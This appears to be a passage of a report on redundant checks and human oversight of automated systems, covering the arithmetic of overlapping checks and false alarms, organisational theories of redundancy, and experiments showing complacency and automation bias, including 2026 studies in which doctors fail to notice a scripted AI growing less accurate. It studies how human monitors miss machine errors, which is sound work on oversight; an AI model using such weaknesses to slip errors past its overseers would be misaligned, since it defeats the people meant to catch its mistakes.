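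Removing the first check does little harm, since it raises the number of undetected errors only from 1 to 10. Removing the second raises it to 100, and removing the third raises it to 1,000. Each removal adds ten times as many undetected errors as the one before, although the records initially showed the same small figure of 9 for each check. If three departments each rely on that figure to remove "their" redundant check, no checks remain.

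The order of the checks also distorts the record. Suppose three equally good checks work in sequence, each catching 90% of the errors that reach it. Out of 1,000 errors, the first check catches 900, the second 90 and the third 9. The person doing the last check may go weeks without finding anything and will look idle, or even feel idle, only because the people before them did their jobs.

Unique catches also measure a check's value only while the other checks are working. In the earlier example, the analyser misses 200 of 10,000 faults a year, and the reviewer after it catches 80 percent of all faults, including 80 percent of the analyser's misses. In a normal week the reviewer makes about 3 unique catches. If the analyser stops working for a week, about 192 faults reach the reviewer, who catches about 154 of them, roughly as many as the reviewer's unique catches in the other 51 weeks combined.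 An assessment based on a normal month would therefore leave out about half of the reviewer's unique catches in a year with one such outage.

This assumes that the reviewer performs just as well when the analyser fails, which may be optimistic. A reviewer who rarely sees a fault can lose skill or attention, and may be unable to handle fifty times as many faults. If so, the check is worth less than calculated, but its count of unique catches in normal weeks doesn't show this either.

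### How false alarms accumulate

When any check can stop the work, each added check brings more false alarms, which limits how many are worth having. Suppose each of *k* independent checks wrongly stops a share *f* of sound cases. A sound case passes all of them with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ, so at least one check stops it with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. When *f* is 5 percent, two checks wrongly stop 9.75 percent of sound cases, four stop 18.5 percent and ten stop 40 percent.

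Sound cases usually far outnumber faulty ones, which makes this worse. If 100 of the company's 10,000 changes are faulty, four independent checks that each miss 10 percent catch practically all 100. They also stop about 1,840 sound changes, so only about one stop in 19 is for a real fault. Adding the fourth check stops about 420 more sound changes and catches, on average, fewer than 0.1 more faults.

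Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) describe how even a very sensitive automated detector with a very strict threshold often gives mostly false warnings because the danger is rare, and people then learn to ignore it. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007), designers usually set alarms to go off easily because they think a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, but frequent false alarms can lead operators to disregard the aid. A redundant check may therefore weaken the human check behind it.

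Correlation between checks lowers the total false alarm rate, but it also makes the checks more likely to miss the same errors. If all four checks stop the same odd-looking but sound changes, the total false alarm rate stays close to 5 percent. An ideal pair of checks would wrongly stop exactly the same sound changes and have no missed errors in common, though a real pair may not come close to this.

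An organisation can also require two independent checks to agree before the work stops. False alarms then fall from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, but the pair misses any error that either check misses, which is 19 percent of errors. A majority vote among three checks misses 2.8 percent of errors and wrongly stops about 0.7 percent of sound work, so it does better than a single check on both measures. As before, these figures assume that the checks are independent. If two checkers share a blind spot, they will outvote the one who sees the fault.

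### Combining a person and a machine

A checker can usually reduce misses by being more suspicious, but this produces more false alarms. *Signal detection theory* separates this choice from the checker's ability to tell faulty cases from sound ones. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, explain that the theory gives a common measure for a person, a machine, or the two together. In its usual form, the theory requires every case to be either faulty or sound.

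The theory treats each case as giving the checker some degree of suspicion. Faulty cases cause more suspicion on average, but sound ones vary too, so the two ranges overlap. The checker stops every case above a certain threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faults and stops more sound cases, while the distance between the two averages stays the same. That distance, measured in standard deviations, is the checker's *sensitivity*, written *d*′. If both ranges follow bell curves of equal width,

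*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve.

In an example from Gan and Gan, reviewers working without their automated checker catch 50 percent of errors and wrongly stop 5 percent of sound cases, which gives a *d*′ of 1.645. If they lower their threshold until they stop 20 percent of sound cases, they catch 78.9 percent of errors with no more skill than before.

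When two sources of evidence are independent and a reviewer combines them optimally, the square of the combined sensitivity is the sum of the squares of their sensitivities. In Gan and Gan's example, the reviewers contribute 2.71 and the automated checker 6.25. The total of 8.96 corresponds to a *d*′ of about 3, at which the reviewers catch 91.1 percent of errors at the original false-alarm rate. If real reviewers gain less than this from a checker that reports a graded score, either the two sources overlap or the reviewers don't fully use the checker's evidence, perhaps because they defer to the checker.

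Overlapping evidence can easily remove most of the benefit of a second reviewer. For two equally sensitive checkers whose evidence has correlation *r*, the best possible joint sensitivity is *d*′√(2/(1 + *r*)). Two reviewers like those in the example would together catch 75 percent of errors if their evidence were independent, 60 percent if the correlation were 0.5, and 50 percent, the same as one reviewer, if their evidence were identical. *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection* (Sorkin and Dai, 1993) covers larger groups, where the best possible result depends on the number of detectors, their correlation and each one's sensitivity.

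Those results assume that something combines all the evidence perfectly. In many workplaces, a machine raises an alarm and a person then decides whether it is right. Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled this arrangement in *Systems with Human Monitors*, with both the person and the machine watching noisy, partly correlated evidence. Designers normally choose the alarm threshold that gives the machine the best balance of detections and false alarms on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best performance for the pair.

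How carefully an operator examines each alarm depends on how often alarms come and what other work the operator has. A setting that looks ideal in a test of the machine may therefore send a busy operator more alarms than they can investigate. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could greatly improve the whole system by choosing the setting with the operator's workload in mind. Their result comes from a model, and how much a particular workplace would gain depends on how its operators behave.

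People also tend to combine evidence less well than the theory allows. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that operators shift their threshold toward the aid's advice, but by less than they should. The sums of squares are therefore best read as upper limits on what a person and a machine can achieve together.

### What organisations rarely measure

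Most organisations can count the errors that each check caught. They seldom know how many errors got past all the checks, since those leave no record until they do harm, and without that number they can't calculate a conditional miss rate. They also rarely know how many of the cases a check stopped were sound, or how the check would perform if the one before it were removed.

The overlap between two checks gives a reliable estimate of the faults both missed only if each check is as likely to catch a fault the other missed as one the other caught. Biologists use the same method to estimate a fish population, marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a later one. Suppose the colleague and the analyser both examine every change and each catch 900 faults, 855 of them the same. The colleague has then caught 95 percent of the faults the analyser caught. If the colleague also caught 95 percent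 of all faults, there were about 947. The two checks caught 945 different faults between them, so only about 2 seem to have escaped.

But two checks that each miss 10 percent of faulty changes, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, would produce exactly these figures on 1,000 faulty changes, and 55 would escape both. The method assumes that the checks are independent, which is in doubt. When the checks share more blind spots, they agree more often on what they catch, and the record looks better. To find the 55, the company needs a source of known errors that depends on neither check, such as seeded errors or customer complaints.

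## Theories of redundancy in organisations

Reliability calculations for overlapping checks treat each check as unaffected when another is added or removed. But in a real organisation, a reviewer may read less carefully once a second reviewer is added, and managers may take more risks when they feel well protected. Partly for this reason, researchers have disagreed for over half a century about whether redundancy makes organisations safer.

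### Overlap as protection against error

The political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap between public agencies in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), when reformers tended to see it as waste. He began with an emergency landing he had lived through, in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to make up for a problem with the rudder. Landau thought airliners were reliable because they were so redundant.

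Landau also argued that redundancy helps an organisation detect its errors. An agency rarely knows in advance which policy will work, so every plan is in effect an experiment and needs something to be compared with. He therefore wanted agencies to try several competing strategies at once and keep them separate. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he warned that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. The article applies this to the F-35 fighter, a single programme that left the US Department of Defense with no alternative to judge it against.

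Likewise, if the payment company hands all code review to the analyser, it will miss faults that reviewers would have caught, and it can no longer compare their findings with the analyser's to see what the analyser misses.

Landau's argument works best if each agency does its job in the same way whatever the others do. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier work on redundancy had taken the agencies' behaviour as given. Two agencies with the same task might compete, or each might leave the hard part to the other.

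### Crews that check each other

According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, three researchers at Berkeley began in 1984 to study what they called *high-reliability organisations*, which do dangerous work every day and have few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described what they saw aboard American aircraft carriers and attributed much of the safety of flight operations to redundancy.

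Their best example is the arresting gear, the cables that catch a landing aircraft by its tail hook. Four machines below deck control the cables, and the crew must set each one for the aircraft's weight. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can tear the hook out, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams in different compartments set the machines by hand, so only a mistake in the control tower could make all four settings wrong, and the tower has its own checks. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening as the settings are read out.

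By April 1987, the carrier *Enterprise* had handled 250,000 landings, which involved about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. Experienced crew members guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. From this, Rochlin and his colleagues estimated an error rate of about one in a million.

The record is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the listeners contributed, because nobody on the ships documented wrong settings that were corrected in time. The listeners may have caught thousands of errors, or the teams below deck may have made hardly any.

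An aircraft carrier has little room for extra people, so most of its redundancy comes from people with other jobs. Units normally work below capacity, so they can take over the tasks of one that fails, and most officers know several jobs besides their own. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck can stop flight operations, and nobody punishes a sailor who is wrong. All this takes constant training, because about half the officers leave every year. When the Navy saved money by cutting one ship's preparation by two weeks, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise. Rochlin and colleagues judged that the risks were visibly higher, though the crew got through it.

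The main weakness of this research is that the Berkeley group chose organisations for their good safety records. Less safe organisations may have just as much redundancy, and nobody can tell without studying them. Dulac and colleagues also question how good the records were. One of the Berkeley researchers counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and hadn't. Dulac and colleagues argue that almost any organisation still in business would pass that test, and that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same school, concedes that the units in the original studies didn't necessarily represent their larger organisations.

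Naval flying has become safer. Flight Safety Australia gives the Navy's figures as 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. Redundancy among the crew can't explain all of this improvement, because the ships also changed. For example, carriers gained angled decks, which let an aircraft that misses the cables take off again instead of hitting whatever is parked ahead.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

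Perrow, who thought accidents inevitable in complex and tightly coupled systems, had a much lower opinion of redundancy. He argued that every safeguard is one more part that can interact with the others in ways nobody planned, and that people who feel protected take more risks. His examples include the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. As Dulac and colleagues retell it, a piece of zirconium added for extra safety broke off in 1966 and blocked the flow of coolant, melting part of the core.

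The Fermi accident proves that a safeguard can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. It doesn't show how often this happens, since nobody writes up the many safeguards that do no damage. Estimating that requires accident rates, and these don't fit Perrow's theory very well. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that he classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled. Yet no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he classed as fairly loosely coupled, has historically been very dangerous.

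Perrow admitted that his rough idea of how often an industry had accidents might have influenced how complex and tightly coupled he judged it to be. If so, any match between his classification and the accident record is partly circular.

### How extra guards could backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned of three ways this could make the sites less secure.

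Adding guards can introduce a hidden common-cause failure, because any new guard might be working for the attackers and a single insider could defeat the whole force. If one recruit in 1,000 is an insider, a force of ten has about a 1 percent chance of containing at least one, and a force of 50 has about a 5 percent chance.

Redundancy can also fail through *shirking*, in which people do less because they expect others to do the job. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that they missed the error partly because there were so many of them. But if the reviewers all worked from the same drawings, a mistake in the drawings would explain why they missed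 it equally well, and that would be a common-cause failure. Experiments on pairs of human checkers can test for shirking better than a single crash can.

The last is *overcompensation*, or taking more risk because one feels protected. The crew of the space shuttle *Challenger* died in 1986 after both rubber seals failed at a joint in one of its booster rockets. According to Leveson and colleagues, managers had launched it in cold weather partly because they believed the second seal would hold if the first failed.

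Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards are not like spare parts and added to Sagan's list of problems. Guards on longer shifts get tired, and managers who need recruits quickly may skimp on background checks. But he pointed out that these are only reasons for managers to think carefully about how many guards they use, not evidence that extra guards fail to help.

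A larger guard force can also improve security in some ways. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, so having more colleagues might make each of them more willing to fight. With more guards, a plant can also require that nobody is ever alone at a critical point, which makes it harder for an insider to act. And a single traitor would be a disaster in a force of five but may not matter much in a force of 20.

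Bunn then showed how much depends on the assumptions about shirking. If each of *n* guards has a chance *e* of stopping an attack, independently of the others, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Sagan's illustration has a single guard who is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried three alternatives. In two of them, each new guard cuts everyone's effectiveness by a fixed percentage of what it was. In the last, a lone guard is only 10 percent effective, and each new guard makes everyone a fifth better, up to a force of ten. Working through the formula gives these chances of stopping an attack:

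| Guards | Minus 15 points each (Sagan) | Minus 15 percent each | Minus 5 percent each | Plus 20 percent each, from 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 9 | 0% | 87% | over 99% | 99% |

Even under Sagan's assumptions, adding a second guard helps. The collapse at six guards comes from subtracting the same amount for each added guard until nothing is left. Bunn found this implausible because many sites employ large guard forces. He knew of no public data showing which curve is right and suggested collecting some from mock attacks, though guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk.

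Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation in which managers keep hiring guards until the site seems safe enough. The results supported common-cause failure and shirking, but only common-cause failure reduced security on its own. As managers hired more guards than they could supervise, more insiders got in and the attackers grew stronger. Security fell, and managers responded by hiring even more guards. When supervision grew along with the guard force, security reached its target.

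Shirking alone made the guard force inefficient, and it also made the insider problem worse. In the equations from the earlier conference version, ten guards at full effort provide 10 units of protection, 12 provide only 8.4, and it takes about 18 to match the original ten. Hiring enough guards eventually makes up for the lost protection because Ghaffarzadegan assumed that a guard's effort never falls below 55 percent. In Sagan's illustration, effort could fall to zero, and this difference in assumptions explains much of the disagreement.

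Overcompensation didn't reduce security by itself either. It led managers to take on more dangerous facilities whenever they felt safe, so the site never built up a security margin and insiders could easily disrupt it. All of these results come from equations with invented numbers. They help show which assumptions matter, but they aren't evidence about real guards.

### Removing the hazard instead

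Leveson and colleagues think that Perrow and the Berkeley researchers were arguing about different kinds of system. In their view, air traffic control is safe because its designers kept it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors that hardly affect one another and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere. Neither system is complex or tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, so their good safety records don't refute him. Rochlin and colleagues had themselves noted that air traffic controllers deliberately stay far from the limits of safety.

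The sailor can stop a landing without knowing what the rest of the ship is doing, because calling off a landing at sea is almost always safe. It is riskier at a busy airport, where pilots who abandoned a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Similarly, a reviewer at the payment company can usually block a change without doing harm, but not if the change fixes a security hole that thieves are already using.

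The carriers were also unusual in that their technology changed slowly and their crews understood nearly all of it. Their redundant checks therefore mostly had to catch lapses rather than design mistakes, which duplicates tend to repeat. Leveson and colleagues illustrate such a mistake with the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. Engineers knew that the spacecraft's legs would produce a brief false signal when they unfolded. The software, following its specification, treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines. Every part worked as designed, so a duplicate of any part would have done the same.

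Leveson and her colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and would rather remove the hazard. Designers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, loosen the coupling between parts, or use plugs that fit only the right socket. The ranking comes from an earlier book by Leveson, and the examples illustrate it more than they prove it, but the idea is sensible. If the payment company's database rejected any record with an empty limit field, nobody would need to check for code that crashes on one.

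People can only remove hazards they have thought of. The database rule does not cover the next unusual kind of record, which a support worker or on-call engineer might notice without having been told to look for it. Removing a known hazard is therefore a good reason to drop the checks that guard against it, but not to drop a person who also notices other things.

### How unused defences wear away

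Organisations can also lose checks without anyone deciding that they are useless. The engineer Jens Rasmussen explained how in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Managers always look for cheaper ways to work, and staff look for easier ones. Both quickly see the results, but nobody can easily see how close they have come to an accident. Many small, reasonable adjustments gradually bring the work nearer to the limit of what is safe.

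Overlapping defences hide this movement. When one defence lapses, the others still stop the errors, so the lapse looks like a saving. Several departments may be making the same saving at once.

Leveson and colleagues reproduce Rasmussen's analysis of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable without knowing how their decisions would combine. Dulac and colleagues cite a similar account of NASA, in which the agency's fear of losing its budget slowly weakened vital procedures. Contractors replaced some of the agency's own staff, and contractors risk losing the customer if they report bad news.

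Checks can also be lost without budget cuts. Norman notes that the most dedicated workers will prop open a locked door with a waste basket if the lock stops them getting their work done.

Rasmussen's account is persuasive, but most of the evidence for it comes from looking back after an accident. An investigator who looks for eroded procedures will probably find some almost anywhere. Studies cited by Dulac and colleagues found that even nuclear plant operators routinely depart from written instructions, often for good reasons. Erosion also does not seem inevitable. The carrier crews still set the arresting gear by hand in 1987, and changed a proven method only after a unit had shown that another method was better.

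### What should happen when a check goes

The theories lead to different expectations about what happens if the payment company stops having a colleague read each change. Perrow and Sagan wrote mainly about adding safeguards, so their rows in the table apply their arguments in reverse, which may not be valid. For example, a reviewer who became careless after gaining a colleague won't necessarily become careful again after losing one.

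| Theory | Expected result of removing a check | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Landau | More errors get through, and the organisation is less able to tell | Seeded errors get through no more often once the overlap has gone |
| High reliability | Ordinary days look much the same, but people recover less well when something fails | Similar crews without spare capacity or knowledge of each other's jobs recover equally well |
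| Perrow | In a complex, tightly coupled system, accidents may become rarer because there is less to go wrong | Extra safeguards reduce accidents in systems that researchers classified before looking at their accident records |
| Sagan | The remaining people take more care and managers take fewer risks, so safety may improve | The remaining people miss as many seeded errors as before, and managers take the same risks |
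| Leveson and colleagues | Little harm follows if designers have removed the hazard, and more if the check was catching random lapses | Extra checks prevent more accidents than removing hazards does, for the same money |
| Rasmussen | Nothing seems to happen, so more checks go, until an error gets past all that remain | Organisations under pressure to save money keep checks that have caught nothing for years |

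Landau and Sagan disagree most directly, and conditional miss rates show when Sagan would be right about shirking. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults because each relies a little on the other. If their misses are independent, 4 percent of faults get past both. Removing one reviewer then helps only if the other, working alone, misses fewer than 4 percent, which would mean cutting the miss rate by more than four-fifths. But if the second reviewer misses 75 percent of the faults the first one misses, 15 percent get past both, and a lone reviewer who improves from 20 percent to 14 would do better than the pair. Shirking is therefore most likely to make a second reviewer harmful when the two miss mostly the same faults, and in that case the second reviewer adds little anyway.

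A few months without visible problems after the change could mean that the remaining reviewers are taking more care, which would fit Sagan's argument, or that the other checks are covering for the missing one, which would fit Rasmussen's. The company could tell which by planting errors before and after the change and measuring whether the remaining reviewers catch a larger share of them afterwards.

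## Experiments on one person overseeing an automated system

Since at least the early 1990s, psychologists have been introducing errors into automated systems to test the people overseeing them, at first mostly in flight simulators and more recently with doctors. In a laboratory, they can choose when the system fails and give the same task to people working without it. The comparison separates the effect of the system from the difficulty of the task, which an employer can seldom do.

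### Watching a machine while doing something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored the gauges and corrected faults. They had to step in when the computer missed a fault. The computer's reliability stayed the same through four half-hour sessions for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

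An earlier report from the same laboratory, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gives more detail on an experiment with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The computer caught 14 at the high setting and 9 at the low one, which left 2 or 7 for the person. After 40 minutes, people whose computer's setting varied caught more than 80 percent of the faults it missed. People whose computer's setting stayed the same caught far fewer, although both groups had done equally well when they watched the gauges without the computer.

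The researchers called this *complacency*, meaning that people check less because they assume all is well. They suggested that people who repeatedly see a machine behave the same way form a fixed idea of it and stop revising it. The level of reliability made no clear difference. People whose computer always missed 7 faults in 16 were no better at catching the missed faults than people whose computer always missed 2, though these subgroups were small.

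In the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off, which in effect measured how much capacity the participants had in reserve. Those used to automation of constant reliability got better at catching faults when they had to catch them all themselves, but they still did worse than the other group.

When people had nothing to do but watch the gauges, complacency disappeared and they caught the computer's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Divided attention therefore seems to be a large part of the problem, and a reviewer at the payment company who only approves refunds may do much better than one who also answers the phone. But Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

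### Following wrong instructions

The computer in those experiments could fail only by not giving an alert, but many aids also give instructions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied both types of automation bias error: *omission errors*, where a person misses something the aid failed to flag, and *commission errors*, where a person follows the aid's incorrect instruction.

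Researchers gave 80 students a simulated flight with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, that called for pressing a button. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid sometimes failed and that the other instruments never did.

According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, the aid gave no prompt for six events in the experiment. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, and students without it missed 0.18. For another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

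The aid helped students on the other 88 events, where it was right. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 83.03 of these, compared with 71.85 for students without it. Over all 100 events, the aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses and the unaided students 83.68. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), though, treated the results as a warning about modern cockpits.

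By the same figures, the students added little as overseers. Someone who always followed the aid would have got 88 events right. The students corrected 5.64 of the aid's 12 errors, a conditional miss rate of 53 percent, but mishandled about 5 of the events it got right, so they did less than one event better than they would have by always following it.

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. They would have been safer without it if a mistake it caused did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as one it prevented.

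Excessive trust explains less of this than one might expect. The aid announced 94 percent of events, but students guessed that it announced about 81 percent. They underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount, yet still followed the wrong ones. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the instruments made more errors of both kinds, so some of them may have left the monitoring to the aid regardless of how reliable they thought it was.

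### An AI that gets worse

Those students knew that the aid would sometimes be wrong. An overseer may instead have to notice that a good machine has started to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors could do this. They gave 48 participants 40 recorded heart sounds to classify as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that they described as 96 percent accurate in tests.

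The researchers had in fact scripted the advice. It was right on 9 of the first 10 recordings, 6 of the second 10, 5 of the third 10 and none of the last 10. Each recording came with a picture of the sound. For the last 10, the researchers used pictures from other recordings as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81.45 percent in the first block to 58.33 percent in the last. Half the recordings in each block were normal, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. The participants scored better than the AI in the last three blocks, so they corrected some of its errors. But they scored worse than the AI when it was working well, and when it was working badly they scored worse than people who judged the recordings without AI. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked about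 changes in the system, 18 said so.

The paper calls all its participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents working under supervision and 11 were experienced doctors. Experience made no measurable difference to the results, though 11 experienced doctors are too few to rule one out.

Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, doubts that a credit officer or claims assessor approving fifty outputs a day would do better than doctors who knew they were in an experiment. He may be right, but a claims assessor can often phone the claimant or look up a document, while the doctors had only the sound, the picture and a few facts about the patient.

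### Forming a view before seeing the machine's

One popular remedy is *cognitive forcing*, which here means that people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. This is meant to keep the machine's answer from anchoring their thinking, so that they look for evidence themselves instead of reasons to agree.

Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half their participants to work this way and expected them to do better. Overall they did no better, and in the last block they scored 52 percent, against 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The evidence that the technique did harm is weak, though, because each group had only 24 people and the published averages and spreads give a 95 percent range for that gap of roughly −2 to 27 percentage points.

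People who had given their own answer before seeing the AI's advice also made errors, which anchoring on the first answer can't explain. Their unaided answers showed no measurable decline over the four blocks, even with the mismatched pictures, but after seeing bad advice they changed enough right answers to lower their scores. Their confidence in their own judgement had fallen faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led people to doubt themselves when they and the AI disagreed.

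This was reasonable at first, given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor is right 80 percent of the time and believes the AI is right 96 percent of the time, with independent errors. The probability that the AI is right and the doctor wrong is 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192, and the probability of the reverse is 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032, so when they disagree, the odds favour the AI by 6 to 1. But if the AI's accuracy has dropped to 60 percent, the probabilities become 0.12 and 0.32, and the odds favour the doctor by almost 3 to 1.

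The doctor would need to know how earlier disagreements had turned out to discover that the odds had changed, and the published procedure included no such feedback. Doctors often lack it at work too, because a patient whose heart murmur everyone missed goes home undiagnosed. Even feedback may not be enough. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) report in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

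Even without feedback, people disagree with an AI more often as its accuracy falls. The same doctor would disagree with a 90 percent accurate AI in 26 percent of cases, and with a 60 percent accurate AI in 44 percent. In a block of ten recordings, disagreements would rise from two or three to four or five, which anyone might attribute to a few hard cases, but the rise would be obvious across several hundred cases from a whole hospital.

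Collecting people's own answers first may therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve their decisions, because it gives the hospital something to count. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect a malfunction than a doctor treating patients under time pressure. However, collecting answers first makes every case take longer.

### Experience, training and explanations

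Experience protects people in some experiments more than in others. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated these shares of mammograms correctly:

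| Radiologists | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still gave a wrong rating more than half the time. The experiment compared accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after right ones, not with the accuracy of radiologists working alone, so some of the gap may be due to the right suggestions helping.

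*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which fluent explanations attached to wrong AI answers reduced non-physicians' accuracy by about 21 percent, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

One possible reason for the difference is that an explanation gives an experienced doctor something to compare with the patient's symptoms, whereas a bare "abnormal" or a number on a mammogram scale doesn't. However, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when engaging with the explanation was easier than doing the task unaided and people had good reason to scrutinise the answer. In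 Spatola's own research, aids that give direct answers were associated with growing reliance, after which people were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

Training has had mixed results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial that tested whether wrong advice from a language model misleads doctors who have studied such systems and can choose whether to consult them. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, 44 physicians took 20 hours of training and then diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's suggestions available. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

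The newsletter reports that physicians anchored on the confident suggestions despite their training, and concludes that training doesn't prevent automation bias. The trial suggests that 20 hours of training doesn't always prevent it. But every participant had the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Skitka's report describes an experiment with 144 students that compared kinds of training. Those who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, against 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying "Verify" beside each one made a clear difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors, perhaps because people have nothing to verify when the aid gives no instruction.

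### From the laboratory to the workplace

The aids in these experiments were wrong far more often than most employers would tolerate. Skitka's erred on 12 percent of events, and the heart-sound AI erred on half the recordings. If the payment company's refund system made one mistake in 1,000 and a reviewer checked 200 refunds a day, the reviewer would see about one mistake a week. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 99.9 percent of the time. Errors this rare are probably harder to catch than those in the laboratory, but an experiment would need about a week of each participant's time to observe one.

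Parasuraman and his colleagues tested a machine that was at most 87.5 percent reliable, and extrapolated that complacency could limit performance even with machines that are more than 99 percent reliable. Their participants used the machine for only two hours, which is too short to show how habits or skills change over months.

Other differences could make real overseers better. Students flying a simulated plane for course credit and doctors listening to a recording can't harm anyone. People at work have more to lose, and they can usually ask a colleague or wait for another test. On the other hand, people at work may be tired or rushed, while participants who know that a researcher is watching may take unusual care. The 53 percent miss rate for Skitka's students therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate for any particular workplace. The comparisons between groups are more informative, because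 people with and without the aid faced the same artificial conditions.

### Whether a tool should have to beat people

A growing number of human-factors researchers have concluded, somewhat reluctantly, that organisations should use automated tools for high-stakes decisions only where the tools are clearly better than people. They reason that people stop watching a tool that usually works, so the tool should be good enough that their inattention hardly matters. On this view, an obviously poor tool is less dangerous than a fairly good one, because people distrust the poor tool and keep checking it.

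The experiments give little evidence that poor tools keep people alert. People working with a computer that consistently missed 7 of every 16 faults were as complacent as those whose computer missed 2. Most participants in the heart-sound study reported no decline, even though the AI was wrong half the time in one block and all the time in the next. A poor tool may be safe if people can tell that it is poor, but they often can't.

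Requiring a tool to be better than people is a sensible minimum for high-stakes work, but it doesn't protect against a tool that gets worse later. The heart-sound AI would easily have met this requirement at its advertised performance. The requirement also doesn't cover how well people and the tool perform together, and an overseer can lose the advantage of a good tool.

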